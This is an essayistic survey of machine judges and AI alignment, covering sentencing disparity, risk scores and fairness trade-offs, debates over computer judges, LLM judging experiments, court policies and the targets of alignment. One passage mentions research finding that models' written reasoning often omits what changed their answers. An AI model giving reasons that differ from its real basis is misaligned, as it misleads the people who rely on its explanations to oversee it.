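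Judges still differ in the sentences they give. In 2021 TRAC, an organisation that collects court records, found that in half of federal courthouses the median difference between judges' prison sentences was at least 16 months. In seven of the 159 courthouses it compared, the judges' typical sentences were the same. Some gaps may reflect different cases, and TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* warns that differences between judges are not necessarily unwarranted.

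### A risk score is not a sentence

Other courts have used computers for a narrower task, predicting what a defendant will do. A risk score might estimate the chance that police will arrest someone again within two years. Anyone can check such scores by waiting. If 1,000 people each have a score of 30%, police should arrest about 300 of them. (An arrest is only a proxy for a crime, since police miss many offenders and arrest some innocent people.)

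Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the risk that an offender will reoffend would not settle how long the sentence should be. A habitual shoplifter may have a 90% chance of stealing again, and a man who killed his business partner may have a 2% chance of killing anyone else. Hardly anybody thinks the shoplifter should serve longer.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how to use such scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. A report to the judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares a person's history and answers to questions with data about other offenders. It rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

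Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret, that the scores described groups rather than him, and that the program factored in his sex. The court rejected his appeal but ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and that the scores may not be the deciding factor. Reports that contain the scores must also carry warnings, including that some studies have raised questions about whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

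The court was right to separate the prediction from the sentence, but that distinction is hard to follow in practice. The court allowed judges to use a low score as a reason to keep an offender out of prison. If two people would otherwise both go to prison and one avoids it because of a low score, the score has affected who is imprisoned.

Bail decisions depend much more on prediction than sentencing does. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. They used data on about 750,000 defendants who faced a bail decision between 2008 and 2013.

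The researchers could not know whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, so they started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could observe. The algorithm chose the riskiest of these to jail as well, until the total share jailed matched that of a stricter judge. Judges in the same court saw similar mixes of cases, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

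In a simulation based on this work, using the algorithm reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

Kleinberg and colleagues warned that the algorithm might look better than the judges only because the judges were also pursuing other aims, a problem they called omitted-payoff bias. A judge might release a risky defendant because her children would otherwise go into care, and data on court appearances would record only that she failed to return. The researchers checked some other aims and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and the share of jailed defendants who were black or Hispanic. They could not check aims that the data didn't record.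 The results are strong evidence that judges predicted poorly, but weaker evidence that they made bad decisions overall.

Prediction tools have since become a regular part of American criminal justice. New Jersey introduced a risk assessment in 2017 when it largely abandoned cash bail, and New York City introduced a new one in 2019 that estimates whether defendants will return to court. Pennsylvania's judges began receiving a risk assessment for some sentencing decisions in 2020. Software that recommends the sentence itself is rarer. Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began testing it in drug possession and rape cases in 2020, and judges could depart from its recommendations.

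### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Even a score that only predicts reoffending requires a decision about values, because it can be fair to two groups in one sense and unfair in another. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the risk-scoring tool COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. That report was largely correct, and so was the reply from COMPAS's maker that a high rating meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

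The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a formula in 2017 that explains how this can happen:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The symbols have these meanings:

- **p** is the share of a group that reoffends.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
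- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool nevertheless rates high risk.

Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 3,000 people each. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags as likely to reoffend do so, and it fails to flag 30% of those who reoffend. Half of group A reoffends, compared with 30% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
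|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 900 |
| Of these, rated high risk (70%) | 1,050 | 630 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 1,750 | 1,050 |
| False alarms | 700 | 420 |
| People who don't reoffend | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 20% |

The third row follows from the PPV, since 1,050 is 60% of 1,750 and 630 is 60% of 1,050. Subtracting the second row from the third gives the false alarms. The tool treats the groups alike in two ways. A high rating is equally reliable in both, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people in group A who do not go on to reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high rating as their counterparts in group B.

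A programmer can remove this difference only by creating another. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 20% while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would mean missing 70% of the group's reoffenders instead of 30%. If the tool still missed only 30%, the PPV in group A would have to rise to about 0.78, so a high rating would mean about a 78% chance of reoffending in one group and 60% in the other. The conflict disappears if both groups reoffend at the same rate or if the tool makes no mistakes, but courts can rarely count on either.

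The formula shows which combinations are impossible, but it gives no reason to prefer any of the possible ones. Someone in group A who would never have reoffended can reasonably complain about the higher chance of a false alarm. A judge can reasonably want a high rating to mean the same thing for everybody. People in either group who live near offenders may care most about how many reoffenders the tool misses.

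How much a false alarm matters also depends on what the court does with the rating. If a high rating leads to an extra year in prison, a false alarm takes away a year of someone's freedom. If it leads to an offer of a place on a job scheme, a false alarm does little harm, and the difference between 46.7% and 20% matters much less. Police may also arrest people in group A more often for the same behaviour, which would make the group's reoffending rate look higher than it is. Better data could help correct this. Correcting the rates would change the size of the conflict, but would end it only if the rates turned out to be equal.

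### When is an algorithm good enough?

The limits of calculation don't justify leaving everything to judges, whose record is not reassuring. The legal scholars Mirko Bagaric and Dan Hunter have argued that computers could make sentencing more consistent and transparent and reduce the influence of judges' unconscious biases. They have a strong case where sentences vary for reasons nobody defends, such as the day of the week or a judge's impatience at the end of the afternoon, because a program's answer doesn't depend on either.

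In *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, Bracanovic (2026) argues that the belief that human judgement is irreplaceable in sentencing may be unfounded. He relies on preference utilitarianism, which the philosopher Peter Singer defended for decades but later gave up. On this theory, an action is right if it best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects, with equal interests counting equally. But anyone who accepts this theory has already taken a side in the dispute about punishment. A judge who believes that the burglar deserves eight months, whatever anyone prefers, would not accept it as a neutral standard for comparing human judges with algorithms.

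The Danish philosopher Ryberg argues in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* that if unequal sentences are unfair because they depart from what offenders deserve, more uniform sentences are not always better. Suppose two thieves each deserve six months, but one judge gives the first thief six months and another gives the second twelve. A program that gave them both twelve would remove the inequality by punishing the first thief too harshly as well.

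Jesper Ryberg has also asked how anyone would know that an algorithm performs well enough to replace people. He points out that, for risk scores, the kind of error matters as well as overall accuracy. Suppose one tool makes 200 false alarms and misses 100 reoffenders, and another makes 100 false alarms and misses 220. The second makes more errors in total, 320 against 300, but it is still preferable if a false alarm is more than 1.2 times as bad as a miss. No test of accuracy can determine how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

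Ryberg argues that a sentencing algorithm should come closer than human judges do to the sentences that follow from the best theory of punishment. He rejects requiring it to match judges' decisions, because judges make mistakes. If bias led a judge to give eight months when he would otherwise have given six, an algorithm that correctly gave six would fail that test. But philosophers don't agree on the best theory, and most of their theories don't determine how many months a burglar should serve. The same difficulty arises if the algorithm only advises a judge, since someone still has to decide whether sentences are better with the advice or without it.

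The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao would compare algorithms with today's judges rather than with an ideal nobody has achieved. Van Wingerden and Plesničar, in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, reply that we can't tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing the ideal. They seem right about cases where judges disagree over values. If an algorithm gives the burglar treatment and a judge gives him eight months, we can't say which did better without deciding what the sentence was for.

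But some improvements don't need an agreed ideal. A life sentence for shoplifting, a slip in adding up previous convictions, and a judge's forgetting his own usual practice are mistakes under almost every theory of punishment. Software could help with such errors today by showing judges how their sentences compare with their colleagues'. Uhl told the Cambridge Institute of Criminology that the harshest judge in a district may not know it, because judges assume that everyone else sentences as they do. A judge who learned that she gave burglars twice the usual term would then have to work out whether she had been careless or disagreed with her colleagues about what burglars deserve.

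## Whether a machine should judge if it can

Even if a program sentenced people as well as the best judges do, it might be wrong to make it a judge. Two computer scientists argued about this in 1976: John McCarthy, who had defined problems by their tests twenty years earlier, and Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, published that year, Weizenbaum reported that McCarthy had once asked, "What do judges know that we cannot tell a computer?" and had answered, "Nothing".

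Weizenbaum had been uneasy about such ideas since the 1960s, when he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known role, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (D'Amato, 1977) reports that his secretary had watched him write the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists proposed a version that could treat several hundred patients an hour.

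McCarthy attacked Weizenbaum's book in his review, *An Unreasonable Book*. He took the book's first main point to be that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied having said this and said he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might become. But he argued that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs, because a computer learns about the world differently from a person. He also held that people should not give computers certain tasks, however well computers might perform them.

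Weizenbaum objected to giving computers the task of judging. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes his view that computers can make judicial decisions, and may even get some right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". On the same page of his book, Weizenbaum made the milder objection that because nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise, nobody should yet give one a task that demands wisdom. Building a wise computer would remove the milder objection but not the first, which needs a separate argument.

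The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to three steps:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot express every part of human experience.
3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

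Buchanan thought the first step too simple, since an election is better for treating every voter as an anonymous unit. In an early draft of his review, McCarthy (1976) objected that Weizenbaum's hostility to analysing living things as interacting parts would, if taken literally, rule out medicine. Weizenbaum had an answer to this in the case of surgeons. He wrote that a surgeon has to feel some distance from the patient while cutting, but should still see the patient as a whole person. That makes the principle more reasonable but harder to apply to a machine, which may have no attitude to the patient.

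McCarthy mainly disputed the second step. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), he pointed out that people who are deaf and blind come to see the world much as others do, despite having had very different experiences. The example shows that understanding can survive the loss of two senses, but not that it could survive without a body, a childhood or a fear of death, all of which deaf-blind people have. Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), McCarthy still placed no limit on how well a program might come to understand people, but called this "just an opinion".

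Language models have since learned a great deal of what people know about one another by training on human writing, a method neither man discussed in these exchanges. A model can now describe remorse, and how offenders fake it, in more detail than many judges could. McCarthy looks largely right about what people can tell a computer.

However, his question was about knowledge, and a judge also needs authority. Weizenbaum worried that people would hand that authority to machines. *Judging Computation* records him saying in 1985 that the thing to fear was that "inherently human problems", such as social and political ones, would increasingly be turned over to computers.

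### D'Amato's computer judge

Anthony D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, used the idea of a computer judge to test whether the rule of law is possible. If the law determines the right result in every case, a computer that holds all the law should find that result, and a human judge's judgment might add only bias. D'Amato assumed for the sake of argument that the law was completely determinable, and asked what society would gain and lose by installing the machine.

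His computer would learn from past cases. Legal researchers would read every reported decision, enter the facts that mattered to the court, and record the result as +1 if the plaintiff won and −1 if the defendant won. The computer would then use multiple regression, a statistical method, to give each fact the weight that best fits the past results. A lawyer could type in the facts of a new case and receive a score. A positive score would mean a win for the plaintiff, and a score near zero would mean that the precedents were divided. Juries would still decide disputed facts.

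D'Amato wanted to start with procedure and with choice of law, which is the question of whose law applies when, for example, people from one state have an accident in another. Imagine forty past cases, scored +1 if the court applied the law of the state where the accident happened and −1 if it applied its own:

| Ten past cases of each type | Accident state's law | Court's own law | Average score |
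|---|---|---|---|
| Car, parties from different states | 9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Plane, parties from different states | 6 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Car, both parties local to the court | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Plane, both parties local to the court | 2 | 8 | −0.6 |

Regression on these cases gives

score = 0.2 + 0.6 × car − 0.8 × both local

where "car" and "both local" are 1 if true and 0 if false. For a plane accident between two local people the score is −0.6, so the court applies its own law. For a car accident between two local people it is exactly 0. D'Amato suggested that a higher court could review every case scoring between −0.05 and 0.05, and that its ruling would then go into the computer.

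A high score shows only that past courts agreed, and a later court can reject what they agreed on. D'Amato discusses *Wilcox v. Wilcox* (1965), in which a passenger sued over a car accident in Nebraska, although everyone involved, including the insurer, was based in Wisconsin. Nebraska's law would probably have barred the claim. Under a long line of Wisconsin precedents, the law of the place of the accident applied, but Wisconsin's supreme court overruled them on grounds of public policy. A computer trained on those precedents would have chosen Nebraska's law.

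D'Amato wasn't sure that this would have been worse. The insurer may have set its premiums by the old rule, and a legislature could have changed the rule for future accidents only. But he accepted that public policy is "a matter of weight, not a matter of fact", and he wanted a human court to make the final decision on it. His computer would therefore return the part of the case that depended on values to the court.

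He admitted that the computer would stop the law from developing between statutes, and that litigants might find it dehumanising in disputes about more than procedure. He thought the savings were worth it for procedural questions, where he guessed that most people would rather have a cheap and prompt decision than a correct one. Criminal trials would be the worst place to begin. American juries sometimes acquit people in defiance of the law, and a computer that must follow the law could never provide that safeguard.

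D'Amato also accused Weizenbaum of ignoring costs. He argued that most people who need a psychotherapist can't afford one, so their alternative to a computer may be no help at all. He didn't extend this argument to courts, because litigants don't pay the judge. That now looks like a mistake, because litigants still have to wait for one. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. For people at the back of such a queue, a human judge may be little more help than a therapist they can't afford.

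### Should only the results count?

Some lawyers would accept or reject machine judges based on their results. Eugene Volokh proposes a legal version of the Turing test, in which a panel of experts reads opinions written by human and machine judges. If the machine's opinions persuade the panel at least as well, he sees no objection in principle to using it. He argues that the machine need not follow legal rules in any deep sense, because "rule-following is as rule-following does". Richard Susskind similarly warns against assuming that a machine must copy how people work to do their jobs.

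Cass Sunstein adds that algorithms are more consistent than judges. In one study of American asylum claims randomly assigned to judges, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Human judgement arguably served the first judge's applicants badly.

Sunstein's point applies better to a fixed formula than to a language model, which usually picks its words partly at random and may answer differently if a lawyer rephrases the facts. Courts could reduce this variation by fixing the model's settings and the form of the question. But if they all used one model, it could make the same mistake in every court, whereas judges' mistakes vary.

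### Hard cases and values that nobody has fixed

In *On (Human) Adjudication*, Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that some cases will remain beyond any algorithm, however capable. The paper appeared in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* in September 2026. They describe three kinds of hard case. In a *novel* case, social or technological change has produced facts that the law was not designed to address. In an *imprecise* case, everyone agrees on the facts, but the legal standard doesn't settle whether they meet it, as when a jury must say whether 40 miles an hour was reasonable in light fog. In a case of *incommensurability*, the court has to weigh interests that have no common measure, such as a newspaper's freedom and a family's privacy.

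The argument runs as follows:

1. A hard case can only be decided by settling how much some contested value matters.
2. An algorithm can decide only if someone has fixed the relevant values beforehand.
3. In a hard case nobody has, because fixing them is what the court is there to do.
4. So an algorithm cannot decide a hard case in the way a court does.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) is an example of novelty. Police had obtained, without a warrant, months of records showing where a suspect's phone had been. Under precedents from the 1970s, people lost their constitutional claim to privacy in information they gave to a bank or telephone company. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that those precedents did not cover phone location records. All nine justices knew the precedents, and studying them further could not have shown how much privacy matters when a phone records its owner's movements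 all day.

The second premise is the weakest. A language model will decide *Carpenter* and write a plausible opinion without being given weights for privacy and policing. Training has left it with dispositions that work somewhat like values, much as upbringing and a legal career leave a judge with values. If a judge can extend those values to a new case, we need a further reason to say that a model can't.

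Alston and Lehr anticipate the objection that AI might develop something like values through training, and they have a better argument if that objection succeeds. They write that AI moves the political choice in judging from the courtroom to the people who design and govern the system, rather than removing it. This holds even if the model reasons very well. Americans argue in public over who should join the Supreme Court because they know that judges' values affect how hard cases are decided. If a company's training methods affected those decisions instead, its engineers would be making choices that voters and senators now fight over, perhaps without realising it.

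This argument supports public control over the choice of model, but doesn't by itself show that the judge must be human. A legislature could hold hearings on a model as it does on a nominee. It could also test the model on thousands of invented cases first, which a nominee would refuse to go through. Alston and Lehr themselves would let AI assist in routine matters and help restrain bias and inconsistency, while people decide the hard cases.

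### Who answers for the decision?

Tasioulas starts from a modest idea of the rule of law. Courts should decide cases by rules that people could have known about and followed. He thinks this matters because it respects people as able to reason about what to do. He then argues that a machine judge would fall short even if all its decisions were correct:

1. Someone whom a court judges is owed a decision that the court reached because of the law, with reasons that show this.
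2. They are also owed a decision-maker who has committed to that decision and can answer for it.
3. An AI system cannot commit to anything, because it cannot step back and consider whether to uphold the law at all.
4. So replacing the judge takes away something that people are owed.

The first premise excludes decisions that are right by luck. Tasioulas mentions an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but relied on whether the picture contained snow. He also describes Lex Machina, a system said to use facts such as the names of the judges and law firms to predict American patent cases better than patent lawyers do. A litigant who lost because of her law firm's name would have a fair complaint, even if she would also have lost had the law been properly applied.

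A language model can at least write legal reasons, but Tasioulas asks whether those reasons led to the decision or merely followed it. This is still a serious worry because researchers have found that models' written reasoning often omits things that changed their answers.

One objection to the second premise is that there are always people who can answer for what the machine does, such as the officials who chose to install it and the engineers who chose its training data. Tasioulas agrees that they have a responsibility, but says it is of a different kind, because they answer to everyone for the system as a whole, while a judge answers to a particular defendant for a particular sentence. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even knowing that a human might make more errors.

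That preference deserves some weight, but it may depend on the offenders imagining a judge who listens. Judges also hurry and write reasons to fit a conclusion they have already reached. Tasioulas replies that a human court could at least do better, which gives people something to hope for. This seems little comfort to an asylum seeker facing the judge who admits 5%. Chiao's proposal to compare algorithms with today's judges is strongest here, because the applicant is owed a competent decision as well as one that someone can answer for.

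Still, Tasioulas expects machine judges to be acceptable in some areas of law and not in others, depending on what is at stake. A driver contesting a parking fine might gladly give up an answerable judge to get a decision by tomorrow. Our burglar, facing months in prison, has more reason to want a judge who must look at him and explain the decision.

### Do judges need human virtues?

Nathalie Smuha makes a different case in *Poetic justice in the age of (Generative) AI*, which Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) featured in November. She draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea that a good judge needs some of the abilities of a good reader of novels. One can turn her ideal into an argument against machine judges:

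1. Judging well requires seeing the parties as individuals with dignity, and using emotion and imagination to understand their situation.
2. These are human virtues, which a machine can imitate but does not have.
3. So a machine cannot judge well, however much law it knows.

Smuha doesn't draw that conclusion. She thinks that because generative AI can mimic some human qualities, it might strengthen or weaken these virtues in judges, depending on its design and use. A judge who has never been poor could ask a model what losing a car would mean to a night-shift cleaner with two children, but would understand the cleaner less by relying on the model's summary of the case instead of listening to her. To guard against this, Smuha suggests "frictional" systems, designed to make the judge keep thinking.

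The first premise is open to doubt, because emotion can mislead a judge as well as inform one. People sympathize more readily with those who resemble them or speak well in court. Whether emotion improves judicial decisions is partly a question of fact, and experiments on judges give some reason for concern.

### A war crimes appeal, tried on judges and on a machine

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international war crimes tribunal. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was, in ways that had no bearing on the legal question, and which side a precedent supported, though the precedent was not a strong one.

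The precedent had no detectable effect, while the defendant's characteristics had a large one. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Various instructions failed to make it behave more like the human judges.

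Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a dispute over a car accident that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 federal judges. The main question was which state's law applied, which belongs to the same field D'Amato had picked for his computer in 1977. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges.

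The war crimes study compared only 31 judges in four groups, about eight in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. Running a model many times on one file is also more like asking one judge repeatedly than asking many judges. The experiments covered only two cases, a small part of the law. Both had an answer, or at least a leaning, that the experimenters could identify in advance, so neither tested the hard cases that concern Alston and Lehr.

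The machine's consistency may not be a merit. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges' apparent weakness may be a strength, since a judge can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result. We can't tell from the 52% whether the judges did this. Some may have misread the law, and others may have preferred one outcome regardless of the law.

One way to tell a good departure from a bad one is to ask whether the judge would state the reason for it in open court. The Wisconsin judges in *Wilcox* broke with precedent and explained that their state's policy required it, so lawyers could criticise the explanation and legislators could reverse the decision. In the war crimes appeal, no judge wrote that the defendant deserved to win because he was more likeable. Sympathy was therefore an influence on the judges and not one of their values, and it was a merit of GPT-4o that sympathy did not affect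 its rulings.

Its deference to precedent is harder to assess. Following precedent protects people who relied on the old rule, as D'Amato said of the insurer in *Wilcox*, but a court that never departs from precedent leaves every correction to the legislature. Tasioulas points out that departing from a rule needn't produce arbitrary results if judges do it reliably and for good reasons. Legal rules can also allow for mercy, as when guidelines permit a shorter sentence for remorse. A rule-following machine could apply such a guideline, but somebody would still have to decide whether the remorse was real.

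The experiments also weaken one of the arguments against machines. Tasioulas wants the stated reasons to be the ones that produced the decision. The judges in the war crimes appeal failed that requirement, apparently without noticing. A court could at least rerun a case through a model with the defendant's characteristics changed and see whether the result was different, which nobody can do with a judge who has already decided the case.

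### What courts now allow

Most official policies allow AI to help judges but not to replace them. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court told the country's courts that AI must not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. The High Court of Kerala, in India, went further in July 2025 and barred the state's district courts from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment.

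The European Union's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if a court uses it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, fall outside this category. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but that humans must still make the final decisions. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for such systems until 2 December 2027.

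A rule that a person must make the final decision may change little in practice. Suppose a model drafts decisions for a judge who has forty short cases in an eight-hour day, or twelve minutes per case. She may correct the model often if she reads every file, but if she reads only the drafts, she will sign nearly all of them, and the defendant will have an answerable judge in name only. A court could check which she is doing by inserting some drafts with deliberate errors and counting how many she catches.

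South Korea is moving AI closer to the sentencing decision. In December 2025, its Supreme Court adopted a staged Judicial AI Roadmap whose stated tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. In *Governing adjudication with AI*, Choi and Oh (2026) reviewed Korean research on predicting judgments and found that lawyers and engineers had hardly worked together. No study they reviewed had both an engineer and a lawyer as authors, and none of the legal work evaluated a Korean model.

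Choi and Oh want constitutional principles, such as the duty to give reasons and the rule that punishment must fit the offender's guilt, to shape these systems from the start. They also want developers to predict three things separately: whether the defendant is guilty, which provision of the law applies, and what the sentence should be. A model trained only on the sentences of convicted people cannot output "not guilty", so a choice that an engineer might regard as a detail of the dataset matters to a defendant who denies the charge.

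## What it means to know what people want

A machine that makes decisions for people or advises them needs some idea of what they want. But "what they want" can mean several things, which may conflict even within one person at one time. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six targets that developers might set for an AI system: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

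### A smoker asks for cigarettes

Suppose a man gave up smoking three weeks ago and asked the assistant on his phone to help him. On Friday night, after a row at work, he types, "Get me twenty cigarettes as fast as you can."

His *instruction* is to get cigarettes fast. A machine that took it literally, like the magic that grants wishes in the stories Wiener cited, might pay a courier £60 to deliver a £16 packet.

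His *intention* was presumably an ordinary delivery at an ordinary price. But three weeks ago he also formed an intention to stop smoking, which he has never withdrawn. Gabriel points out that an intention can be irrational or misinformed even when the machine interprets it perfectly.

A *revealed preference* is a preference inferred from a person's behaviour. If a man has bought cigarettes nearly every day for ten years, a machine that went by his behaviour might order them before he asked. But if he also bought nicotine patches three weeks ago, he could be someone who likes smoking and is trying a short break, or an addict who would much rather not smoke. Many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, so a machine has to assume something about how rational a person is to infer what he prefers.

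An *informed preference* is what he would want if he were rational and knew the relevant facts. It probably counts against the order, because by morning he would regret smoking. To work this out, the machine has to correct the preferences it observes, and his behaviour doesn't show how. The correction also wouldn't protect everyone. Gabriel, following David Hume, accepts that someone can have full information, reason well about means, and still pursue a harmful end.

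The man's *interest* is what is good for him, whatever he thinks about it. By this standard the machine should refuse, but it should also refuse a contented smoker who has never thought of stopping, which many people would find bossy. Gabriel himself objects that something can be in a person's interest even if he has no right to it, as with a successful theft.

Gabriel defines a machine aligned with *values* as one that does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this. The man may believe that adults should run their own lives, which is a reason to place the order, or that he owes it to his daughter to stay healthy, which is a reason not to. Gabriel favours this target partly because it can combine the others, for instance by letting people direct the machine unless they would harm someone else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues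 that his definition is too vague to use. The paper defines values as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely means to something else. To apply this definition, a researcher could ask the man what mattered to him when he decided to give up.

His instruction, his intention that evening and most of his purchases favour placing the order. His informed preference and his interest favour refusing, and his values could support either choice. A machine that knew all six would still need a reason to follow one over the rest.

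### Preferences that change with the question

So far we have assumed that the man already has preferences for the machine to find. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced some of the best-known evidence against this assumption.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94.

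In the first experiment, 173 male students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. A student who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

Carelessness can't explain the reversals. If they were slips, about as many students should have chosen the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet, but 83% never did so. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, because they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

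Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price on a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the risk of losing. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less.

The students in the first experiment only imagined the bets. In a later one, 14 students played for real money after careful training, and 11 reversed at least some of their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the test in a Las Vegas casino, with a professional dealer and the players' own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). The 44 players who finished a game included seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. They chose the safer of two favourable bets 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they put a higher price on the other bet.

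Such inconsistency can cost money. Suppose a student prices the long shot at 600 points and the safe bet at 400, but would rather play the safe bet. An experimenter can sell him the long shot for 600, swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for 400. The student is 200 points poorer and owns neither bet. After the real-money experiment with students, the experimenter tried to talk 11 of them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how he could take their points this way, and two refused to change anything.

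The nine students who gave way could have become consistent by changing either their choice or their price, and the argument about losing points gave them no reason to change one rather than the other. So they may have corrected a mistake without uncovering what they really preferred. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) hold that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, rather than simply reporting preferences they already had. That fits the gamblers well. It fits less well where people have long experience of the options, since someone who hates liver will avoid it however the menu is worded.

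### Preferences that adapt to bad circumstances

Even a stable preference can be a poor guide to what someone needs. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that a person with a life of misfortune and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations". Economists and philosophers call preferences that adjust to hardship in this way *adaptive*.

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen discussed a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said that they were ill or in indifferent health. Among widows, who were generally a badly deprived group in India, only 2.5% did. A machine that shared out medicine according to these answers would have given nearly all of it to the men. (Some of the widows may have felt ill and thought it improper to complain. Then the fault would lie in their answers and not in their preferences,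 but the men would still have got the medicine.)

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for aligning AI, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. But correcting for adaptation is risky because people also adapt in sensible ways. A pilot who loses her sight and comes to love teaching has changed her preferences to fit what is possible, but it would be insulting to tell her she doesn't really want to teach. One partial test is to offer people the option they lacked and see whether they take it. This would help with the widows, but not with someone whose circumstances nobody can change.

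### When neither option is better

Some choices stay hard even for a person who is well informed and has not adapted to hardship. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one where they would have material security but no political freedom. Freedom and security may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures both.

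A machine that gives each of two options a single score can get only three results: the first scores higher, the second scores higher, or they tie. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues for a fourth possibility. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she defends the small-improvement argument, which others had used before her. Suppose a woman thinks hard about whether to stay or move and judges that neither is better. Then the employer abroad offers her another $100 a year.

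1. Staying is not better than moving, and moving is not better than staying.
2. Moving with the extra $100 is better than moving without it.
3. Moving with the extra $100 is still not better than staying.
4. If staying and moving were equally good, anything better than moving would also be better than staying.
5. So staying and moving are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

Premise 2 is hard to deny. Premise 4 follows from what "equally good" means, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is heavier than the other. Premises 1 and 3 are easier to question, because one option may be better even though the woman hasn't worked out which. Chang answers with a case where ignorance is less likely, in which someone compares how coffee and jasmine tea taste to her. She can judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better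 than the coffee either.

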